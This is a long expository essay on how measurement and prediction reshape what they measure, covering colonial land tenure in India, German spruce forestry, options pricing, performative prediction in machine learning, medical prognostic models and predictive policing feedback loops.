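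The difference in fertilizer use between landlord districts and others was only about one kilogram per hectare before 1965 but nearly 16 afterwards, which is odd timing for a colonial inheritance. High-yielding seeds arrived in those years, and the state began to invest heavily in the countryside. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that old hostility between landlords and tenants made it harder for people in landlord areas to press together for schools and irrigation. After 1965, states with many landlord districts spent 29 rupees a head on development, compared with 49 in other states. *The Long-Term Effects of Colonial Land Tenancy* (2025) offers some support, finding that households in landlord districts have narrower social networks and are less inclined to solve communal problems together. But Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, found that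 areas without landlords were already ahead before independence, so politics after 1965 would explain less of the gap.

The study provides less evidence about the Permanent Settlement than one might expect from its subject. It leaves out Bangladesh, which covers most of old Bengal, and it groups landlords whose payments to the government were fixed with landlords whose payments the government could raise.

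### The dispute over the Central Provinces

In a 2013 journal article, Iversen and colleagues objected to how Banerjee and Iyer's study had classified the Central Provinces, in central India. In the 1860s the British had made village headmen there, known as *malguzars*, the owners of their villages. Banerjee and Iyer coded nearly all these districts as wholly under landlords, like Bengal. But surveyors had measured every field in the Central Provinces, and many tenants had secure rights and rents that the malguzar could not raise.

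Iversen and colleagues used the original settlement reports and district gazetteers to work out what share of the land such tenants held. The share ranged from about 10 per cent in Mandla to 63 per cent in Betul, apart from two districts that they counted as having no landlords. They recoded only 21 of the 166 districts and reran the same analysis.

| Advantage of districts without landlords | Original coding | Central Provinces recoded | Central Provinces left out |
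|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated share of cropped land | +6.5 points | +2.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Fertilizer per hectare | +10.7 kg* | +8.3 kg* | +3.4 kg |
| Yield of 15 main crops | +16%* | +9% | −3% |
| Rice yield | +17%* | +11% | −2% |
| Wheat yield | +23%* | +19%* | +5% |

An asterisk means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Iversen and colleagues conclude that the original finding is fragile. Banerjee and Iyer replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to "A re-examination of Banerjee and Iyer"* (2013).

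The recoded figures weaken the original finding less than the number of results that lost statistical significance suggests. The estimate for overall yields falls to 9 per cent, but its margin of error runs from about −6 to 24 per cent and still includes the original 16. Leaving the region out weakens the finding more, because the range then ends at about 12 per cent, below the original estimate. Iversen and colleagues also repeated the test based on the date of conquest, which now implied that districts without landlords used 116 kilograms less fertilizer per hectare. The average district used under 25, so that result is too imprecise to support either side.

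Much of the argument is about what "landlord" means. Banerjee and Iyer had good reason to count the malguzars as landlords if the word means the person who owes the revenue and holds the title, but not if it means someone who can raise rents and evict. But tenants' security in the Central Provinces came partly from the Rent Act of 1859, which already applied in Bengal when the British extended it to the Central Provinces in 1864. By the second definition, some land in Bengal should also count as non-landlord, yet both sides coded Bengal as wholly landlord. Iversen and colleagues could count protected tenants in the Central Provinces because surveyors had listed them in the 1860s, but Bengal's government had made no such list.

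In later work, *Persistent effects of colonial land tenure institutions* (Ratnoo, 2024) compares nearby villages rather than whole districts. These villages fell under different tenure systems through an accident of the early nineteenth century. In 2012 the former landlord villages had more poverty and lower consumption than the villages of independent cultivators. The cultivator villages had secured more public investment in the early decades, and the landlord villages had been unable to adopt the new farming technology. Neighbouring villages share soil and weather, so this comparison is better evidence than the district figures that landlords had lasting effects, at least in the area studied.

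### Ownership, the fixed payment and colonial power

Officials could create landowners without leaving cultivators exposed. The malguzars' title was as much an official invention as the zamindars', and the British administrator Baden-Powell called it "an almost wholly artificial tenure", but the officials who created it also recorded the tenants and limited what the new owners could do to them. In Bengal, the records and limits came decades after ownership. The harm to cultivators in the meantime came largely from giving zamindars an enforceable title while leaving the customary obligations between zamindars and cultivators unwritten.

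The fixed payment is the best explanation for the missing records, and Lee thinks a weak state did more lasting damage than landlords. When he added the land tax of 1931 to Banerjee and Iyer's analysis, the apparent effect of landlords fell by about half and mostly lost statistical significance. Each extra rupee of tax per acre was associated with a 14-percentage-point increase in the share of land under irrigation. But the British built nearly all their canals outside landlord areas, and irrigated land could bear a higher tax, so the tax may partly reflect canals that already existed. A weak state could also be one way landlords did their damage, rather than a separate cause.

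The effect of colonial power is harder to assess from these studies, because Banerjee and Iyer and their critics compare districts that were nearly all under British rule. Verghese's *Colonialism, Landlords, and Public Goods Provision in India* (2018) compares the princely state of Travancore with two neighbouring British-ruled areas. The British areas had less social welfare, which he attributes to officials who strengthened landlords, even though the revenue system there dealt directly with cultivators. *Impact of Colonial Institutions on Economic Growth and Development in India* found that districts once under direct British rule had 39 per cent less night-time light per person, a rough guide to income, in 1993. If the British tended to annex the more fertile areas, as Banerjee and Iyer suggest, poor land probably does not explain the difference.

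Colonial rule also helps explain why the settlement lasted so long. British officials came to regret it and campaigned to abolish it. But zamindars were among the few Indians who consistently supported the regime, and the government did not want to break its promise to them. Cultivators had little say until the last decades of British rule. Within a few years of independence, Indian states began passing laws to abolish the zamindars' position between the cultivator and the government.

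## The German forest replanted to match the forester's tables

In the late 1700s, officials in several German states tried to predict how much wood their forests would yield over the next hundred years. Forests were among the largest parts of the state economy, and people needed wood for heating, building, and making iron and glass. After the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, officials feared that wood was running out. A survey of the Palatinate, begun in 1767, described woods so bare in places that a bird could hardly fly from one tree to the next.

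Few foresters could make such a forecast. In Prussia the posts often went to retired soldiers, and the work had more to do with hunting than with trees. In a chapter of *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider, 1990), the historian Henry Lowood describes how officials trained in public finance and mathematics took over. Scott draws most of his account of German forestry from this chapter.

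### From coloured nails to the standard tree

The more careful foresters of the old school divided a wood into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to grow, and felled one plot a year. This worked fairly well for underwood, which grows back quickly, but badly for tall timber, because the amount of wood on equal plots varied more as the trees got older.

Around 1760 Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, began to promote a method based on the amount of wood instead. He gave his assistants nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and sent them through the forest side by side, a few yards apart. Each man judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with a nail of the right colour. At the end of the day Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails from the number he had handed out. He knew from experience roughly how much wood a tree of each size gave, so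 the total was

V = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + n₅v₅,

where n is the number of nails used of each colour and v the usual amount of wood in a tree of that size. If the men had used 400 red nails on trees of about 1 cubic metre, 1,000 blue ones on trees of about 0.3 and no others, the forest would have held about 700 cubic metres. Scott has Beckmann counting only a sample plot, but in Lowood's account the men walked through the forest itself, and sampling came later.

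Other foresters worked on better values for v. Many of their colleagues assumed that a tree's value rose in proportion to its diameter. In the 1760s Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor in the service of Saxony-Gotha, pointed out that a tree is roughly a cone. If d is its diameter at the base and h its height, its volume is

V = πd²h / 12.

A tree twice as thick as another of the same height holds four times as much wood. Heinrich Wilhelm Döbel, a leading writer on forests and hunting, saw no need for such exactness, "since you don't measure wood like you do gold". Oettelt went on to chop up stacks of firewood and measure the pieces, and found that about 15 per cent of a stack was air.

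By 1800 a trained forester could measure a sample plot and estimate the rest of the forest from "experience tables" instead of counting every tree. A table might give the volume of wood in a sixty-year-old pine on good soil, according to its height and girth. The tree in the tables was the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, an average that need not match any real tree in the forest. Heinrich Cotta, who ran a forestry school at Zillbach, wanted foresters to know the tables so well that they could look at a tree and recall its entry. He conceded that the only sure way to find a tree's volume was to cut it up and measure it.

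Cotta argued that mistakes about single trees would cancel out over a whole forest, which is true if the mistakes are independent. If the estimate for one tree is typically wrong by 20 per cent, the average for 10,000 trees will typically be wrong by 20/√10,000, or 0.2 per cent. But if poor soil leaves every tree with 20 per cent less wood than the tables predict, the estimated total will be 25 per cent too high (100 cubic metres instead of 80, for example), however many trees the forester includes.

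Foresters also needed the tables to predict future harvests. Georg Ludwig Hartig, who wrote instructions for Prussia's foresters, said that a forest should always deliver "the greatest possible constant volume of wood". A forester could measure this year's harvest, but he had to extrapolate later ones from growth on sample plots. One of Hartig's plans extended into the twenty-first century. Cotta asked how anyone could presume to predict harvests that depended on a thousand accidents, but he also gave a method for predicting them.

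### Planting a forest like the one in the tables

During the nineteenth century, foresters remade forests to fit their measurements. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts all at once in straight rows. The forest that Cotta had used as a teaching example gradually changed from an irregular patchwork into a regular grid. This layout let foresters arrange the felling so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind. It also let work crews follow written rules and gave merchants logs of similar size.

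In an old mixed wood, the standard tree was an average of very different trees, but in a plantation of 50-year-old spruces most trees were fairly close to the average, so a few sample plots gave a good idea of the whole. Scott says this let foresters forecast yields successfully. He doesn't compare any forecasts with later harvests, but the claim is plausible because foresters now knew the species and the planting date and had less to guess.

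Planting uniform forests did not correct errors in the tables, however. In 1905 the forest scientist Adam Schwappach published a yield table for oak based on 133 plots, 99 of which he had measured only once. It overestimated how much trees grow after thinning, and he had to produce a new version in 1920, after measuring the plots again.

Foresters favoured the Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and gives valuable wood. They first planted it to restore overused woods, and the first crop earned so much that few went back to mixed forest. Scott reports that about three-quarters of the species in the old forests were broadleaved. By the mid-1980s conifers covered 69 per cent of West Germany's forest, and spruce, fir and Douglas fir alone covered 42 per cent, according to figures in Bergen, Behrndt and Pfister's *Germany*. Foresters had also planted spruce far outside its natural range,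 as Liesebach, Rau and König (2010) note in *Fichtenherkunftsversuch von 1962 und IUFRO-Fichtenherkunftsversuch von 1972*, a report on two long-running spruce trials.

As early as 1815, August Niemann, in Schleswig-Holstein, opposed turning broadleaved woods into conifer forest because it would change the natural character of the region. Late in the nineteenth century, storms, pests and other damage to single-species stands led foresters such as Karl Gayer to call for a return to mixed woods. Foresters also tried to repair the forests. They put up nesting boxes for woodpeckers and owls, whose hollow trees they had removed, and brought in ant colonies for local schoolchildren to look after.

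Villagers noticed what the new forest lacked before a second crop was grown. In the old forest they had fed leaves to their cattle, cut twigs for fencing, tanned hides with bark and grazed animals under the trees. The foresters' tables included none of these uses. Official records listed people who went on collecting firewood, if at all, as thieves. One of Karl Marx's first published articles was about the theft of wood in the Rhineland.

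### Where the 20 to 30 per cent came from

According to Scott, the new forests were a resounding success for one rotation, the time from planting to felling, which could last eighty years. Problems became obvious only after foresters had planted a second crop of conifers. He quotes a production loss of 20 to 30 per cent.

The figure comes from *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968) by the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that pure spruce commonly fell by one or two site classes over two or three generations. A site class is a grade for how well land grows timber. Foresters usually judge it by comparing the height of the trees at a given age with a yield table.

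Scott found the passage in Chris Maser's book *The Redesigned Forest* (1988). As quoted there, it describes the decline as well known and frequently observed, but names no plots, measurements or studies. *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* is a 52-page survey with a two-page bibliography, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed experiment. Scott also checked the pattern with David Smith, a forestry professor at Yale. This adds a second expert's opinion but no data. The figure is best treated as an experienced forester's rule of thumb.

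The dates are another reason for some caution. If spruces planted in 1800 were felled after 80 years, and the next generation was felled at the same age in 1960, the third generation was eight years old in 1968. Foresters can judge a site class long before felling, and some rotations were shorter, but few people could have seen three full generations of planted spruce.

Plochmann's explanation is plausible. Spruce has shallow roots, but the first generation could follow the deep channels left by the old hardwoods. Later the soil compacted and the roots stayed near the surface, where there was less food. Spruce needles also rot slowly and form an acid layer that leaches nutrients from the soil.

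Scott adds that the first crop lived off fertility that the old forest had built up in the soil over centuries. This is hard to reconcile with his own statement that foresters first planted spruce to revive woods people had overexploited. Villagers had also been taking nutrients out of the soil by raking up leaves as bedding for their animals. Some spruce certainly replaced healthy broadleaved forest, but spruce planted on exhausted land had much less fertility to draw on.

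He also says, without giving a source, that *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered the German language to describe the worst cases of this decline. Most West Germans learned the word in the early 1980s, when scientists and newspapers blamed air pollution, especially sulphur from power stations, for sick and dying trees. The widespread forest death that many people expected did not happen. Spruce on acid soil may have suffered more from acid rain than other trees, so monoculture could have played some part, but the word is poor evidence for a second-rotation decline.

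### What forest science found

Franz Heske, writing for American foresters in 1938, praised a century of German management for "steadily increasing yields". Plochmann's later warning doesn't necessarily contradict him, because a country that replants ruined woods can harvest more timber overall even if second-generation spruce does badly in some places.

Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, reviewed experience from around the world and concluded that obvious declines were rare and came from poor soil management. He thought the dispute would continue until someone showed conclusively that plantations could keep up their yields. This is difficult partly because foresters have usually measured only tree trunks, the part they can sell. Weeding and spacing direct more of a site's water and nutrients into the trunks without changing what the site can support.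 A forester who weeded his second crop more carefully than his first might get as much timber from it even if the soil had become poorer.

Direct measurements make a general loss of 20 to 30 per cent hard to believe. Stands in Central Europe have grown faster since 1870, and Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, attribute this to warmer weather, longer growing seasons and other effects of climate change. Using the oldest experimental plots in the region, Pretzsch and colleagues (2014) found that spruce and beech stands were adding 10 to 30 per cent more volume than comparable stands had in 1960.

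Volume was also a proxy. Pretzsch and colleagues found that the wood had become 8 to 12 per cent less dense since 1870. If a stand produces 20 per cent more volume but its wood is 10 per cent less dense, its output by weight rises by only 8 per cent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), so a forester counting cubic metres would overstate the gain for a buyer who cares about weight.

Spruce could grow faster than before even if the first crop had harmed the soil. Yield tables describe stands growing under constant environmental conditions, as Röhle (1997) explains in *Änderung von Bonität und Ertragsniveau in südbayerischen Fichtenbeständen*, a study of changing site classes in Bavarian spruce. Suppose poorer soil cut growth by 15 per cent while a longer season raised it by 30 per cent. The stand would grow 10.5 per cent faster than before (0.85 × 1.30 = 1.105), and a forester using the old table would conclude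 that the site had improved. To isolate the effect of the first crop, researchers would need to compare first- and second-generation spruce over the same years, on neighbouring plots with the same original soil.

### The spruce losses since 2018

Germany had an unusually hot, dry year in 2018, and more drought followed in the next two years. The Thünen Institute's *Thuenen Report 76*, which contains the proceedings of a tree-breeding conference, mentions that forest owners were already struggling with the effects by September 2019. Two years earlier, German breeders had expected that enough suitable sites for spruce would remain despite climate change.

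The Federal Statistical Office counted about 60 million cubic metres of damaged timber felled in 2020, roughly three-quarters of all the wood cut that year. Insects, mainly bark beetles, damaged about 43 million of that. As a result, spruce fell from about a quarter of the forest area in 2012 to about a fifth in 2022, according to the national forest inventories, and pine replaced it as Germany's most common tree.

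Monoculture and climate both contributed to the spruce deaths. Spiecker reports in *Growth dynamics in a changing environment* that heat and lack of rain slow spruce growth and kill more trees. The drought would therefore have hurt spruces in mixed woods too. It also left them less able to make the resin that keeps beetles out. Many of the trees stood in warm lowlands where spruce does not grow naturally, but spruces also died in huge numbers in the Harz mountains, where the species is native to the higher slopes.

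The share of a stand's trees lost to spruce deaths is the share that were spruce multiplied by the death rate among those spruces. If 80 per cent of the spruces die, a pure spruce stand loses 80 per cent of its trees, while a stand that is 30 per cent spruce loses 24 per cent. Foresters determined the share of spruce when they planted. Drought raised the spruce death rate everywhere, and unbroken stands of mature spruce probably raised it further, because each beetle that left a dying tree had another host close by.

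National totals cannot show how much of m was due to the uniform planting. Measuring that would require death rates for spruces in pure and mixed stands on similar soils during the same drought. But more of a mixed forest would have survived even if its spruces had died at the same rate.

### Why the errors stayed hidden

A forester could predict his timber correctly for eighty years and learn nothing from that about the soil, the beetles or the villagers' cattle. A forester who planted spruce at 25 had retired or died before anyone felled it. Scott estimates that three rotations might take two hundred years, or the working lives of six foresters. With shorter rotations, researchers can check sooner for decline. In the Usutu Forest in Swaziland, where pines were ready to fell after about fifteen years, researchers had measured a third rotation by 1986 and found little sign of decline, except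 on some soils poor in phosphorus.

The harvest took a long time to reveal a problem because trees grow slowly, but foresters could have checked for one within a few decades of planting by comparing the soil under spruce and beech. Germany carried out its first national inventory of forest soils between 1989 and 1992, nearly two centuries after Cotta published his first manual, and repeated it between 2006 and 2008. The two surveys provide an independent record of how the soil changed between them, but they came too late to record what it was like before the spruce was planted.

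## Predictions that produce their own confirmation

German foresters had to clear and replant whole forests before they could forecast timber yields well. A forecast about people can come true with much less effort, because the people who hear it may act on it.

The best-known example comes from finance. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price up to a given date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that Chicago's prices came to fit the formula partly because traders used it. Traders who bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive helped push prices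 towards it.

Anyone can test the fit by running the formula backwards. One of its inputs is volatility, or how widely the share price swings, so an option's market price implies a particular volatility. If the formula is right, options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility, whatever their strike price. In a column reposted by Today in the Markets, MacKenzie writes that tests by the economist Mark Rubinstein found that prices followed the formula until the crash of 19 October 1987. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent that day (MacKenzie 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). When Rubinstein repeated his tests after the crash, he found a systematic mismatch.

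Using the formula may even have deepened the crash. Some investors practised portfolio insurance, using the formula to decide how many share-index futures to sell as prices fell. A few investors could do this safely, but when many did it at once, their sales drove prices down further. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses the crash as its main example of a model that undermines its own assumptions when people trade on it.

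Some critics deny that the formula had much effect on prices. The option traders Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb argue that traders priced options by rules of thumb long before 1973 and kept doing so afterwards. The economists Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh found that investors in Johannesburg between 1909 and 1922 already had an intuitive grasp of how to price similar contracts. If people can get close to the formula's prices without using it, a good fit between the formula and prices in Chicago does not prove that the formula produced the fit. MacKenzie's own claim is fairly modest, as he writes in *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003) that the theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true". The formula seems likely to have had some effect, since people who trade on a formula move prices, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

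### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain why. Suppose a candidate will win 30 per cent of the vote plus four-tenths of whatever share a newspaper predicts. A prediction of 40 per cent produces 46 per cent and is wrong, but a prediction of 50 per cent produces 50. If small changes in the forecast never make the result jump, at least one forecast will come true after people read it. Someone who saw only the forecast and the result could not tell how much the forecast had changed the vote.

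*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines the question in machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction about each person. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges more interest. The higher payments then make a default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once the bank is using that model. Standard theory assumes that the data would be the same whichever model the bank chose. Perdomo and colleagues let them differ, and judge a model by its performative risk:

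PR(θ) = the average error of model θ on data from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data it has brought about. The bank can check for stability by retraining on the data it already has and seeing whether the model changes. To check for optimality, it would need to know what data every other model would have produced, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field.

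Companies often retrain a model when its predictions start to go wrong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the error measure is mathematically well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and changes in the model do not affect people's outcomes too strongly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model.

### Two groups and a model that exaggerates

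A small example from the same paper shows how stable and optimal models differ. Take two groups of equal size. A member of the first has some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ), and a member of the second with probability 1/2 − (μ + εθ). The number μ measures how much the groups would differ anyway, and ε how strongly predictions affect outcomes. The model predicts 1/2 + θ for everyone in the first group and 1/2 − θ for everyone in the second. Its error for each person is the square of the difference between the prediction and what happened, counting a default as 1 and no default as 0. The average error works out as

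1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The stable model has to predict the rates it causes, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The average error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the results are as follows:

| | θ | Predicted rates | Actual rates | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no influence (ε = 0) | 0.1 | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 0.24 |
| Stable model | 0.143 | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 0.2296 |
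| Optimal model | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.225 |

A bank that starts with data from before it had any model will choose θ = 0.1. Its predictions then widen the gap between the groups, so retraining gives 0.13, then 0.139, and soon a value very close to 0.143. At that point the predictions match the outcomes exactly, and further retraining changes nothing.

The optimal model is wrong about both groups. It predicts a rate of 75 per cent where the true rate is 67.5, yet its average error is lower than the stable model's. Its exaggerated predictions move both groups' true rates further from 50 per cent, the point at which outcomes are hardest to predict. This reduces the average error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

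Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means making the data easier to fit, which is a case of fitting the world to the measure. The example shows why ordinary retraining does not find the optimal model. If a bank using the stable model tested θ = 0.25 on its existing records, the average error would be 0.241, so the new model would look worse. The error falls to 0.225 only after the bank starts using the new model. A company that tested several models on live customers and kept the one with the lowest error could end up steering without intending to.

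Researchers have also developed methods that aim for the optimal model directly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observe that stable models can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which an algorithm can find the optimum efficiently. Aiming for the optimum improves prediction, but it also means searching among the populations that different models would produce for the one whose people are most predictable.

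The average error does not show whether those people are better off. In the example, half of all borrowers default whichever model the bank uses, but the optimal model raises the default rate in the first group from 60 to 67.5 per cent and lowers it in the second from 40 to 32.5. If the same figures were for repayment, the first group would gain instead of the second, and every error in the table would be the same.

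The comparison with 60 and 40 per cent is possible only because the example specifies μ. To make the same comparison, a real bank would have to know what its customers would have done without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original theory compares models only with one another. The theory has no term for the case in which nobody uses a model, so it cannot express the effect of introducing one.

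This can also happen when predictions look accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test could distinguish from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such a predictor is valuable. It may well be valuable to a bank that wants to set aside the right amount for bad loans, but its value to borrowers depends on which outcome the bank has made more common.

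In the basic theory, people respond fully and at once to whichever model is in use. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) allows the response to depend on earlier models as well, and lets some groups find out about a new model later than others. In one of its examples, a fixed fraction of the remaining change in behaviour happens in each round. If that fraction is a quarter, an evaluation after one round captures 25 per cent of the eventual change, and one after four rounds captures 68 per cent.

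Some predictions defeat themselves instead. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers fill it. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this case to separate performative prediction from Goodhart's law, because the drivers aren't trying to manipulate the forecast. People sometimes change their behaviour to get a better score, but a prediction can also change outcomes for people who never hear of it, by influencing the decisions of a bank, a doctor or a police chief.

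### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors use prediction models to help decide whom to treat. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts predictions that prevent the outcome they forecast with predictions that help bring it about. A hospital that predicts a patient will soon be readmitted can prevent the readmission by arranging extra care. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

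van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients and still look accurate. Their example is palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to stop giving it to everyone and reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they get no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients whom it would have helped most.

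The centre then checks the model with a standard measure called the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some invented numbers show what happens:

| | Slow-growing tumours: survivors out of 100 | Fast-growing tumours: survivors out of 100 | AUC |
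|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Withholding treatment from the group with the worse outlook leads to twenty more deaths within six months, and the model appears to have improved. Its AUC depends on how well it separates survivors from those who die, and withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between that group and the other patients.

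A different check, calibration, would have revealed the problem, at least at first. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, about 40 per cent survive. Here the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance, but only 20 per cent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if its use changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

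If the centre retrained its model on the new records, the warning would disappear. The model would predict 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Those patients would still get no radiotherapy and 20 per cent of them would survive, so the predictions would be calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues would call the harmful model stable.

A fall in accuracy can also be good news. If doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients and it works, those patients end up looking more like everyone else, and the AUC drops. A hospital that took this as a sign of failure might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret a change in AUC in the simplest setting, where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one:

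| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

They offer this as a way to find out whether a model already in use has done harm, but do not recommend it for evaluating new models. For those, they advise a cluster randomized trial, which randomly assigns some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. The predictions play no part in the second group's treatment, so its outcomes provide an independent record. Where a trial is impossible, hospitals can monitor treatment and outcomes before and after introducing the model, although other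 changes at the same time may affect the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from American and European medical regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance instead.

The study used only simulated data. Harmful models with good AUCs appeared even when the simulated treatments had moderate effects, and sometimes the AUC rose by more than 0.1. This makes the problem plausible in ordinary medicine but does not show how often it happens. The conditions for it exist. For instance, doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to spare patients with a poor outlook the burden of aggressive treatment.

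Intensive care offers another possible case. ECMO is a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival, and a model that puts stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold. ECMO might later improve enough to save many of these patients, but doctors would not find out because none of them would receive it.

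A prediction can block learning in this way even when it does no harm. If a patient would have died even with treatment, withdrawing it doesn't change the outcome, but doctors still can't find out whether the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction affected how the outcome came about. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor forecast. Those patients are useful evidence but probably not typical, since a doctor who ignores a poor forecast may have seen a reason for hope.

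### Sending police where police have been

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. In PredPol, one of the best-known systems in the United States, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same area, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. But police records include only the crimes that residents report or officers discover, and officers discover crimes where they patrol.

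In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to forecast drug crime for every day of 2011. For a comparison independent of police records, they used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm mostly picked places where police had already made many arrests. According to an account by the American Mathematical Society, it would have directed police at Black people about twice as often as at white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding extra crime in the places they were sent, the algorithm recommended those places more and more strongly.

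The survey is a reasonable but imperfect check, since people do not always use or buy drugs near home. Lum's organization, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback would occur even if the estimates were wrong, because using representative data to deploy police makes the next set of data unrepresentative.

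*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the process with an urn of coloured balls. In their example, one officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning someone draws a ball, the officer goes to the matching district, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

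If the districts have equal crime rates, the proportion of red balls eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so the officer never learns that the districts are the same. If a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance, in the long run the officer goes only to B.

That long-run result is mathematically correct, but it takes a very long time to appear. On average, A's count grows as the 10/11 power of B's, so B's count must grow 2,048-fold for the ratio of A's count to B's to halve. If each district started with 100 recorded crimes, a single officer making one visit a day would need more than 5,000 years to reach that point. With rates this close, the starting records and early luck matter far more than the runaway effect.

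The effect is faster when the rates differ more, when officers find more crimes each day and when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland data. They estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day in the district with the most police records and 2.36 in a randomly chosen district. If patrols were proportional to those rates, the first district would get 61 per cent of them. But the police had recorded 609 incidents there and 7 in the other district, and over 1,000 simulated days the first district's share moved towards 100 per cent.

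Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the split of patrols was still wrong, but much closer to the correct one. For these two districts, their formula gives about 66 per cent, when the correct share is 61. Feedback should therefore matter more for drug offences, which police mostly discover, than for burglary, which victims usually report.

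They also propose a correction that requires no change to the software. The police department leaves each crime that officers discover out of the data with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. Suppose both districts have a 10 per cent rate, and officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B. They find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department discards 90 per cent of A's and 10 per cent of B's, which leaves about 9 from each, so the data show equal rates again. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct proportions.

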